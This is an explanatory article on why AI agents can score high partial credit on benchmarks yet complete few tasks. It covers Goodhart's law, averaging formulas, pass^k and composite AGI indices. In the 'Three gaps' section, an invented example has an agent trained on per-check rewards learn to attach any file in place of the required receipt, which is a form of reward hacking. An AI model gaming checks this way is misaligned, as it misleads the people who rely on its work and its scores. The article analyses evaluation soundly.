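# Why AI systems can score well on the parts of a task and still fail the whole

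## Partial credit, full completion and Goodhart's law

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading a system's work on them. Grading is easy when the task is a question with one right answer, but much of what people now want from AI systems takes many steps, such as filling in a form, repairing a program or drafting a contract. For these tasks, benchmark designers often write a list of conditions, grade each one separately and publish the share that the system met. Other designers average results from many different tests into one number. Both kinds of figure can be high even when the system completes very few tasks well enough for anyone to use the result.

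Goodhart's law explains part of the gap between partial credit and full completion. It began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy, and people now cite it as a general warning about targets. Much of the rest of the gap comes from averaging, or from conditions nobody thought to list, and would exist even if no one had aimed at the score.

### An expense claim with one wrong number

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent (a program that operates software on its own over many steps) to file a claim for one hotel bill from a business trip. A grader then checks ten things: whether the agent opened the right form, entered the right employee, dates, purpose, cost centre, category and currency, attached the receipt, copied the amount from it correctly, and sent the claim to the right approver. The agent gets nine of these right but enters the amount as €148 instead of €184.

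An engineer working on the agent will probably think this claim deserves 90%, since the agent got through an unfamiliar form with one mistake. The accounts department will think zero is fairer, because it cannot pay the right sum from the claim.

The score's usefulness depends on what other information comes with it. Someone who knows that the amount is wrong can fix it in half a minute, but someone who knows only that the claim is 90% right has to check all ten entries again, which is most of the work of filing it. The agent would also score 90% if it had copied the amount correctly but chosen a slightly wrong category, an error that many accounts departments would let through. Weights help a little. If the amount counts five times as much as any other entry, getting only the amount wrong lowers the score to 9 out of 14, or 64%. But somebody has to choose that weight, and an accountant and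 an engineer may well choose differently.

A *check*, or checkpoint, is one condition on the result of a task that a grader marks as met or not met. The *partial score* is the weighted share of a task's checks that the system met, averaged over tasks. *Strict completion*, also called binary completion or full pass, is the share of tasks on which the system met every check. If the checks have equal weights, the hotel claim counts as 90% in the partial score and as zero in strict completion.

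A *sub-score* is a score for one part of a task or for one ability. A *composite index* combines scores from several abilities or benchmarks, such as form-filling, arithmetic and translation, into one number. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with weights, that a person or a model uses to grade an output. In *holistic evaluation*, someone, usually an expert, judges whether the whole result is usable for its purpose, either without a rubric or in addition to one. The clerk deciding whether to pay the claim is doing holistic evaluation.

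### How graders reach a verdict

The usual way to check software is with a test, a small program that runs the new code and compares its output with the expected output. For work on a desktop or a website, a script can inspect the state in which the agent left the machine. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how several benchmarks check an agent's work. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, uses scripts that read the final state of a virtual machine and its applications. WorkArena's scripts look up records and fields in ServiceNow, a business-software platform, much as a grader of expense claims would. WebArena, a set of web tasks, combines checks on the agent's answer, the web address and the state of the page. AssistantBench compares an answer that the agent found on the open web with a reference answer.

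Scripts are inexpensive to run and consistent, but very literal. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs marked FAIL on five such benchmarks and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the script marked it as failed. One WebArena agent failed even though it had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked to find. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken. One OSWorld task called for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena had the best result, with no wrong verdicts detected in 24 runs, so scripts can evidently work well when the result sits in well-defined fields.

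But the sample contained only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often a script passes bad work, which is the error most worth knowing about when a score looks high. Dong and colleagues warn that checking only the outcome can reward a superficially correct result that an agent reached through an invalid shortcut, but their audit doesn't measure how often this happens.

A script can't tell a good memo from a bad one, so for open-ended work designers often use a *model judge*, a language model that reads the output and marks it, often with a rubric. This is far cheaper than paying people and far more flexible than using a script, but the judge has to be tested too. In the audit, for example, Dong and colleagues had two models from different companies label all 150 runs, and the two disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure in 74 of them. The labels distinguished nine causes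 of failure, so this is less damning than a split over pass and fail would be. Two groups of people then labelled all 74 disputed runs and 30 of the undisputed ones.

Human experts are the slowest and most expensive graders. They can apply a rubric like anyone else, but the main reason to pay for them is that they can also notice problems the rubric does not mention.

### What Goodhart said about money

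The events behind Goodhart's law took place while Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, Britain's central bank. The Bank wanted to know whether it could predict how much money people would hold from their incomes and interest rates. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that his 1970 estimates showed quite a stable relationship, both for narrow money and for broad money, a wider measure that includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, because if the relationship was stable, interest rates alone would be enough to control monetary conditions.

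The new system began in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. The relationship between the three broke down within a couple of years after Goodhart estimated it.

Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart thinks the change of system caused much of the damage. Banks, now free to compete, offered such attractive rates on large deposits that some borrowers could take out a loan, put the money straight back into a bank and arguably make a profit. Trades like that increase broad money, but a central bank can learn very little from them about what people are buying.

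Two comparisons suggested that this was more than bad luck. In Britain, the relationship for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, stayed stable. Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, but the worst failure was almost always in the one for the central bank's preferred measure.

Goodhart made this point as a joke at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Goodhart (2006), an article on inflation and the European Central Bank, gives the usual wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The 1997 memoir's version is stronger, omitting "tend to", and has a government doing the controlling. In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "just some limited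 empirical observation", so the exact phrasing shouldn't be given too much weight. He also offers a mechanism there. When the authorities change how they control something, the people under control have a reason to change their behaviour to meet the target. The authorities want to claim success, so they may let manipulation pass when they notice it.

The version most people know is shorter and came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) refined the wording in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, connect her remark with examination performance, which is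 much closer to benchmarks than the money supply is.

Later versions of the law lost part of Goodhart's original sentence, which is about a relationship between two things that held until somebody tried to use it. For a benchmark, the relationship would be that systems with higher scores do more useful work. Under Goodhart's law, this relationship should weaken once developers optimize for the score. The law does not imply that every high score is misleading, and it gives no reason to expect the relationship to weaken where nobody has optimized for the score.

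Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, proposed a related law in the 1970s when writing about how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. The claim that the activity itself is distorted goes beyond Goodhart's law. In one of Campbell's examples, a school experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but they lost that value, and damaged the teaching, when the scores became the goal.

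### Three gaps

If the agent in the expense-claim example files a hundred claims, and each one passes nine of its ten checks but has the wrong amount, the partial score is 90% and strict completion is zero. This difference between partial score and strict completion on the same checks is an *averaging gap*. Here it arises without any gaming or any fault in the checks, because the two figures summarise the same marks in different ways. Its size depends on how the errors are spread over the tasks.

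Now suppose the agent passes all ten checks, including the amount, but the employee already claimed this hotel bill last month. None of the checks covers duplicates, so the claim counts as a full pass, but the accounts department sends it back. This difference between passing every check and being usable is a *coverage gap*. Again, it can arise without anyone aiming at the score, because whoever wrote the list forgot a requirement or could not find a way to test it.

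In the third case, the check for the receipt tests only whether the claim has a file attached. This works at first, because an agent that attaches a file has nearly always attached the receipt. Then the developer trains the agent by rewarding it for every check it meets. Any file earns the reward, and finding the right receipt among forty emails is hard, so the agent gradually learns to attach whatever file is easiest to find. After this training, an attached file is no longer good evidence of a receipt. An *optimisation gap* is the part of a gap that appears or grows because people trained, tuned or selected systems on the score.

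An invented example shows how this differs from the agent simply being bad. Before training, 20 of every 100 claims pass all ten checks, and the accounts department can pay 19 of them. After training, 80 pass and the department can pay 56. The share of full passes that are unusable has risen from 5% to 30%. If the claims have not become harder, that increase is the optimisation gap. But the agent also files almost three times as many usable claims as before, so its work has improved greatly even though the score has become a less reliable guide to it. Calling a measure "ruined" tends to hide this possibility.

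Only the optimisation gap is Goodhart's law in the strict sense. The averaging gap and the coverage gap can both exist before any developer has seen the benchmark. Showing an optimisation gap requires a comparison like Goodhart's own between broad and narrow money. The comparison can be between a score that people targeted and a similar score that they left alone, or between the same score before and after people targeted it.

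People use "Goodhart" for all three gaps partly because Strathern's wording is short, memorable and vague about what a target is. The gaps also look alike from outside. A buyer who sees a high score and a useless expense claim cannot tell from these alone which gap is responsible. The gaps also mix in practice, because training on a score usually does its harm through whatever the checks left out.

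Landgrebe and Smith (2026) apply Goodhart's law broadly in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay which argues that general machine intelligence is mathematically impossible. They say the law captures a structure common to test answers that leaked into training data, faulty tests and selective reporting. Selective reporting fits the law because it involves selection on the score. In their example, companies privately tried many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. The essay's evidence for faulty tests is an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model kept failing. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that reject correct solutions. Goodhart's law doesn't explain such tests, because they are wrong whether or not anyone optimises for them, and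 they lower scores. Leaked answers fit the law if a developer trained on them to raise the score, but not if the developer collected them by accident with the rest of the web.

Each kind of gap needs a different remedy. Publishing the strict completion rate next to the partial score reveals an averaging gap and takes little extra work. A coverage gap requires better checks or an expert who looks at the whole result. Even good new checks may stop working against an optimisation gap if developers train on those as well.

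### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a system and to decide what to fix next. Strict completion alone is a poor guide to what needs fixing, because an agent that misreads the request and one that mistypes a digit both score zero. Dong and colleagues found that among genuine failures, bad planning and failure to check results were more common than errors in carrying out actions, which a single success rate cannot show.

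A buyer wants to know how many claims the staff will still have to open. If they must open all of them, a system that scores 90% may save very little time.

Forecasters extrapolate scores to estimate when AI systems will be able to take over some kind of work. They can go wrong by treating a partial score as the share of jobs done, or by treating a strict score near zero as a sign of no progress. An agent that goes from passing three of the ten checks on each task to passing nine has improved a great deal, even though it still hasn't completed any task.

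Counting only fully completed tasks can mislead safety evaluators, who test whether a system could do something dangerous and are reassured when it fails. If a system completes nine of the ten steps in a harmful procedure and a person with some training could do the last one, this scoring will make the system look safer than it is.

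## Why a high average can hide few finished tasks

A partial score adds a task's checks together, while strict completion multiplies them. The averaging gap comes from this difference.

Suppose a task has *n* checks. Let c₁ be 1 if the system met the first check and 0 if it didn't, and so on up to cₙ. Each check also has a weight, w₁ to wₙ, and the weights add up to 1. For one task,

partial score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

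strict completion = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

A missed check lowers the sum only by its own weight, but it makes the whole product zero. The benchmark averages each score over all its tasks. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) defines both scores this way for agents that work by typing commands, except that a check can also earn a fraction of a point. In a four-check example from *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), an agent identifies the right film and director and carries out an operation on a playlist, but gets a birth year wrong, so the product is zero.

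Some benchmarks pool the checks from all tasks and report the share that were met. A task with forty checks then counts ten times as much as a task with four. The formulas below assume that every task counts equally.

### Two agents with ten tasks each

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks, each with ten equally weighted checks. Agent A passes every check on five tasks and none on the other five, so its partial score and strict completion rate are both 50%. Agent B passes nine checks on every task, so its partial score is 90% and its strict completion rate is zero.

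As with the hotel claim, which agent is better depends on how easily someone can find and repair a missed check. Real models don't usually differ this much, but Lai and colleagues found a milder reversal. Of the seven models they tested, the one with the highest partial score came fourth on strict completion.

### If checks failed independently

The simplest model of the averaging gap assumes that a system passes each check independently, with the same probability *p*. The system then passes all *n* checks with probability *pⁿ*.

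When each task has many checks, a system can meet most of them and still finish few tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, averages about 27 checks per task. If a task has 27 independent checks, a system that meets 98% of checks finishes 58% of its tasks. At 95% it finishes 25%, and at 90% only 6%. To finish half its tasks, it would have to meet 97.5% of checks, and to finish nine in ten, 99.6%.

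So raising the partial score from 90% to 95% more than quadruples the number of finished tasks, while raising it from 50% to 55% would leave strict completion at practically zero. Steady improvement in the partial score can therefore appear in strict completion as a long flat stretch and then a sudden jump.

But treating a task's checks as independent predicts far too few finished tasks on *OSWORLD 2.0*. The best system had a partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each of 27 independent checks at that rate, it would have finished about one task in eleven million. It actually finished 20.6% of tasks. To finish that many, it would have needed to pass each independent check about 94% of the time.

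The assumption that checks pass or fail independently is just as wrong for complete failures. MiniMax M3, a weaker model with an average partial score of 22.3%, scored zero on 45% of its runs. If the checks were independent, a model with that average would score zero on about 0.1% of runs.

The passed checks are evidently concentrated in some tasks. Some of the discrepancy may come from the length of the lists. They average 27 checks, but some are shorter, and a system that meets 54.8% of checks would finish about 16% of tasks with three checks if each pass were independent. Tasks also differ in difficulty. A system that is good at spreadsheets and bad at video editing will meet nearly all the checks on one and few on the other.

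Checks within a task also tend to pass or fail together. In *Interlock*, Hao, He and colleagues (2026) describe work in which one decision has consequences in several places, such as a flight booking that also requires changes to a schedule and a budget. They note that outputs can agree with one another and still share an unsupported assumption. If an agent misreads the travel date, the booking, the calendar entry and the hotel dates may all be wrong. One mistake then causes three failed checks, while an agent that reads the date correctly may pass all three. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) also expect errors to be positively correlated from step to step, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

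This kind of clustering raises the share of tasks completed in full, since it packs the same number of failures into fewer tasks. Dependence between checks can also lower that share. Agent B would finish 35% of its tasks if it passed each of ten independent checks 90% of the time, but it finishes none because it misses exactly one check every time. Raising an average to the power of *n* therefore poorly predicts how many tasks a system finishes. It mainly shows how demanding a long checklist would be if the checks were independent.

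### What the average guarantees

Some limits hold however the failures are distributed. Call the partial score *m* and strict completion *s*. Every finished task contributes a full point to the partial score, and every unfinished task contributes zero or more. Strict completion therefore can't exceed the partial score:

s ≤ m

The two are equal when the system scores zero on every task it doesn't finish, as agent A does.

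There is also a minimum. With *n* equally weighted checks, an unfinished task has missed at least one, so it scores at most 1 − 1/n. The share of unfinished tasks is 1 − s, and each of them lowers the average by at least 1/n. The partial score is therefore at most 1 − (1 − s)/n, and rearranging gives

s ≥ 1 − n(1 − m)

Agent B is exactly at this minimum, since 1 − 10 × 0.1 is zero. With 27 checks, the right-hand side is positive only when the partial score exceeds 26/27, or 96.3%. A system can average anything up to that score without finishing a single task.

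| Partial score, 27 equal checks | Lowest possible strict completion | If checks were independent | Highest possible strict completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.8% | 0% | practically 0% | 54.8% |
| 90% | 0% | 6% | 90% |
| 95% | 0% | 25% | 95% |
| 98% | 46% | 58% | 98% |
| 99% | 73% | 76% | 99% |

A high average guarantees fewer finished tasks when the checks have unequal weights, because a system could miss only the lightest check on every task. If that check is worth 1% of the score, the system could average 99% without finishing any task.

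The pass rate on a single check can limit how many tasks an agent finishes. If every expense claim has the same ten checks and an agent gets the amount right on 70% of claims, it can fully pass at most 70% of them, however well it does on the other nine checks.

The minimum holds only if both scores use the same checks. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the partial score is the share of requirement groups that an agent's code satisfies. A strict pass requires satisfying every group and also passing the repository's baseline, which the partial score leaves out. An agent that satisfied every new requirement but broke the baseline each time would have a partial score of 100% and a strict completion rate of zero.

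The same kind of reasoning can be applied to two overall rates when nobody has released results for each task. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents obey a checklist of constraints as well as complete the task. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Cline, completed 43.6% of tasks and met every item on the checklist in 19.0%. It therefore completed between 24.6% and 43.6% of tasks while missing at least one item. The low end assumes it completed every task in which it met the whole checklist, and the high end assumes it completed none of them.

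A reader who has both scores can also work out how the system did on the tasks it failed. If *u* is the average partial score on unfinished tasks, then m = s + (1 − s)u, and so

u = (m − s)/(1 − s)

The average score on unfinished tasks is zero for agent A and 90% for agent B. Two systems with the same overall partial score of 55% can differ widely on this measure. A system that finishes half its tasks averages 10% on the rest, while one that finishes a tenth averages 50% on the rest. The best system on *OSWORLD 2.0* averages 43% on the tasks it doesn't finish.

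That 43% doesn't measure the share of the work done, because an agent can pass some checks by doing very little. *ANCHOR* warns that a failed task can still pass its checklist because some items only prohibit actions and others apply only under a condition that never arose. For example, an agent that crashes in the first minute passes a check against deleting the wrong file. Because *u* is an average, it also can't show whether the system got nearly halfway on every task or almost finished some and never started others.

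### Checks that void the result

With equal weights, every missed check lowers the score by the same amount. This is reasonable when each part of the task is useful on its own. If an agent has to correct ten addresses in a customer list and gets nine right, the company has nine-tenths of what it wanted.

The amount on an expense claim is different, because the other nine entries are worth very little without it. A claim with only the amount wrong would score 10% if the amount counted 81 times as much as each other entry. But then a claim with the right amount and nine wrong entries would score 90%, and the accounts department couldn't pay that one either. No set of weights fixes both cases, because in a weighted sum success on one check can always make up for failure on another.

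The same problem can arise even when designers choose weights carefully. Khanal and colleagues weight the parts of each task by how critical they are. For a bug that makes a program send too many queries to its database, finding the cause earns 25%, a fix that reduces the queries 35%, keeping the data intact 20%, and passing the supplied tests 20%. If those tests didn't happen to cover the damage, an agent could corrupt the data and still score 80%, even though most database owners would rather keep the slow program than lose data.

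Partly finishing a task can even be worse than doing nothing. In one *ClawForge* task, someone has entered the wrong next step for a product release in Seattle. The agent must retire the outdated entry, create the correct one and add a matching calendar event. If it creates the new entry but leaves the old one, the team has two conflicting instructions instead of one wrong one, and may be more confused than before. The partial score still rises with each check the agent passes.

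A designer can deal with this better by multiplying the weighted sum by a factor that is 1 when the system passes every critical check and 0 otherwise, so that a fatal error removes the credit for everything else. Deciding which checks are critical is difficult. *5W1H+Which* (2026) calls some safety and authorization violations "non-compensable", meaning that a technically correct output can't make up for them. It argues that designers must settle which conditions are required, optional or non-compensable before they score anything. Otherwise they could classify an error as minor after seeing which system made it.

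Weights can also enter a score without anyone choosing them. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) grades web agents on individual steps, which it sorts into groups. It reports strict success and three partial scores: the share of steps that are correct, the average share correct within each group, and the share of groups with every step correct. Suppose a task has one group of nine steps and another with a single step, and an agent gets nine of the ten right. If it misses the single step, its partial scores are 90%, 50% and 50%. If it misses one of the nine, they are 90%, 94% and 50%. The second score therefore depends on how the designer grouped the steps as well as on how many the agent got right.

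### Doing the same task again

A language model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail the same task on the next. Someone who runs an agent on thousands of customer requests needs to know how often this happens, which requires a second product, this time of the success probabilities across attempts.

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure for this called *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. In their benchmark, agents handle requests from simulated shoppers and airline passengers. An attempt scores 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent has told the customer everything necessary, and 0 otherwise.

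*Pass@k* looks similar to *pass^k* but is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure how often OpenAI's Codex models could write a short program that passed its tests. The two notations are easy to confuse, and Khanal and colleagues print a pass^8 result from the customer-service benchmark as "pass@8".

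If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, then

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent's chance of succeeding on every attempt equals its chance of succeeding at least once when there is only one attempt, but the two diverge as attempts are added. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three attempts, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated success is even less likely when each attempt requires passing many checks. An agent that must pass 27 independent checks, and passes each 98% of the time, would finish the task on 58% of attempts but would finish it eight times in a row only 1.3% of the time.

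The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested on shopping tasks used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It succeeded on 61.2% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task were equally hard, its pass^8 would be only 2%, the chance of eight successes in a row at 61.2% each. As with the gap on 27 checks, the difference arises because the agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others.

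A Codex model solved three programming problems from Chen and colleagues with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, an average of 36%. If each problem had a 36% success rate, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts (pass^8) would be 0.03%, and the chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) would be 97%. Calculating these chances for each problem separately and then averaging gives 14% and 60%. For the same average, differences in difficulty raise the chance of repeated success and lower the chance of at least one success, so a single average success rate can't replace the rates for individual tasks.

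Those rates have to be estimated from a limited number of attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that putting an observed success rate straight into the pass@k formula gives a biased result. For pass^k, this shortcut gives too high a result on average, because raising the rate to the power *k* exaggerates lucky runs more than unlucky ones. The usual solution is to consider every possible set of *k* recorded attempts and calculate the share of sets in which every attempt succeeded.

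This estimate is right on average but very noisy for a single task, so it is more useful as an average over a whole benchmark. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 ways to pick eight of the ten trials contains no failure, so the estimated pass^8 is 1 in 45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* takes this to be the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. But for an agent whose true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. With ten trials, the estimate can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, though for this agent it averages 17% over many repetitions.

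In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured consistency by running 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

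Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in how consistently they finish a given task. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks, while another has an even chance on every task. Both succeed 50% of the time. Over five attempts at each task, the first agent solves 50% of tasks every time (pass^5) and 50% at least once (pass@5), while the second solves about 3% every time and 97% at least once. A manager who knows which tasks the first agent can do can give it only those, but can't rely on the second for any task.

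Errors in a benchmark also affect these figures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks from the customer-service benchmark because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the original still contains tasks that nobody can solve and others without one fixed right answer. An unsolvable task lowers both pass^k and pass@k. A task without one fixed right answer is worse for pass^k than for pass@k, because a good agent will look unreliable when the grading is wrong.

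The second agent's 97% is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested this with a version of Codex that solved 37.7% of problems on the first try. When it wrote 100 programs for each problem and they used tests to pick a correct one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved only 44.5%.

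## Composite indices of general ability

A composite index usually averages scores across abilities instead of across checks. A model might be very good at mathematics but unable to remember what a user told it yesterday, and the index combines both results into one number.

Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 on four abilities and 10 on a fifth. Its *arithmetic mean*, or ordinary average, is 74, the same as for a model that scores 74 on all five. The arithmetic mean is *compensatory*, meaning that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, point for point.

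Other means penalize low scores more. The *geometric mean* multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so it is related to the product that defines strict completion. The *harmonic mean* divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so the smallest scores affect it most. The *minimum* is the lowest score, so higher scores elsewhere cannot raise it.

| Scores on five abilities | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
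|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74, 74, 74, 74, 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 90, 90, 90, 90, 10 | 74 | 58 | 35 | 10 |
| 90, 90, 90, 90, 20 | 76 | 67 | 53 | 20 |
| 100, 90, 90, 90, 10 | 76 | 59 | 35 | 10 |

Raising the score on any one ability by ten points raises the arithmetic mean by two. It raises the geometric mean by about nine if the ability is the weak one, but by only about one if it is a strong one.

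### One percentage for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and proposes a score for how close a system comes. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from how people's scores on different tests correlate.

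| Ability (each worth 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

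Each ability score is itself a weighted sum. GPT-5 scores 7% for reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, half marks for induction, and none for adapting to unstated rules. Planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as rhythm. A system that couldn't plan at all could therefore score 99%, though it would probably finish very few long tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score "could be misleading". In their example, a system scores 90% but has a form of amnesia because it can't store any long-term memories. They recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total. They also say that the score doesn't directly predict automation, so GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it could do 57% of an educated adult's work.

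Both models are now old, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relies on the original scores.

### A stricter score for the same models

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepts the ten ability scores but objects to averaging them, because a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential. His alternative uses the *generalised mean*, a formula that covers all the averages above:

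Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* becomes very negative it approaches the minimum. Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

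| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Fourati's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the definition's total of 57%. The geometric mean of 16 is harder to explain, because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, and a single zero should make the whole mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. A mean of 16 corresponds to replacing the zero with one millionth of full marks. Using 1% instead would give about 39, and using one millionth of a percentage point would give about 10. No realistic memory test could distinguish a score of one millionth from zero, so the 16 mostly reflects the choice of replacement number.

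Fourati's final score depends less on this choice, but it drops sharply if any ability scores zero. A single zero brings almost all the means with a negative *p* close to zero, and these make up half the range. The system with amnesia would fall from 90% to a little under 40%, even with full marks on everything else. Perhaps it should, but the formula gives the same penalty for a zero in hearing, which matters much less than memory to someone who wants a contract drafted.

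Fourati supports his score of 24% for GPT-5 by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the percentage a model gets on a set of puzzles depends on how hard the designers chose to make them.

He also applies the method to four newer models on 17 benchmarks. None of the scores is zero, but the choice of mean still changes the ranking. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 to 42.3). Much of the reversal comes from one benchmark on understanding screenshots, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%. That difference matters a lot to a buyer who wants an agent to operate desktop software, but probably not to one who wants a mathematics tutor.

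### The Human Development Index

Development economists had a similar argument in 2010 about the Human Development Index, which combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income. Until then, the United Nations Development Programme had calculated the index as the arithmetic mean of a sub-index for each. That year it switched to the geometric mean, so that a high income could no longer make up, point for point, for short lives or poor schooling.

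The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula put too little weight on longevity in poor countries. In an invented example, a very poor country scores 0.40 for life expectancy, 0.50 for schooling and 0.05 for income. Life expectancy then falls by about two and a half years, lowering its score to 0.36, while incomes grow by about 7%, raising their score to 0.06. The arithmetic mean falls from 0.317 to 0.307, but the geometric mean rises from 0.215 to 0.221.

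This happens because the geometric mean responds to percentage changes, and a tiny gain on a very low score is a large percentage increase. An AI model that improved from 1 to 2 out of 100 on memory storage could likewise lose half its score in mathematics without any change in its geometric mean. So a geometric mean still lets a gain in one ability offset a loss in another, but it changes how large the gain must be, which produces some strange trade-offs. Ravallion thought a different formula could have limited substitution between the three components while avoiding most of these trade-offs.

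### Two indices of current models

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average of benchmark results. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category, and divides these weights among nine evaluations.

In the average, a high score on one of the nine benchmarks can offset a low score on another, but several of them score individual tasks strictly. In GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. In FrontierCode, a submission scores zero if it fails any check marked as blocking. AutomationBench gives partial credit for the objectives an agent completes in business software, but gives none if the agent breaks something it should have left alone.

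AA-Briefcase, which covers long business projects, combines a rubric with head-to-head comparisons of models' work to produce an Elo rating, like those used in chess. To fit this rating into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A model rated 1,500 therefore contributes as if it had scored 50%, regardless of what share of its projects a client could have used. Because 15% of the index is calculated this way, a total of 50 doesn't mean that a model finishes half its tasks.

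The category scores are more informative than the total. In a snapshot by Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, from scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. Using a geometric mean would lower the total only to about 24, because the scores aren't uneven enough for the type of mean to matter much. Changing the weights would have a similarly small effect. Version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis announced in September 2026, gave 30% each to agents and the general category and 20% each to coding and science. With knowledge work in place of agents, those weights would raise Mistral's total to 28.

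Weights can also change which system ranks first. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) compares AI systems on fourteen benchmarks in three domains. Grok leads Astra by 22.2 to 21.4 when each benchmark has equal weight, but the same results put Astra ahead by 25.2 to 21.1 when each domain has equal weight.

Totals from different versions of an index aren't comparable. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that the top score on the Artificial Analysis index dropped from 73 to 50 when the index moved to version 4.0. The score fell because the new version was harder.

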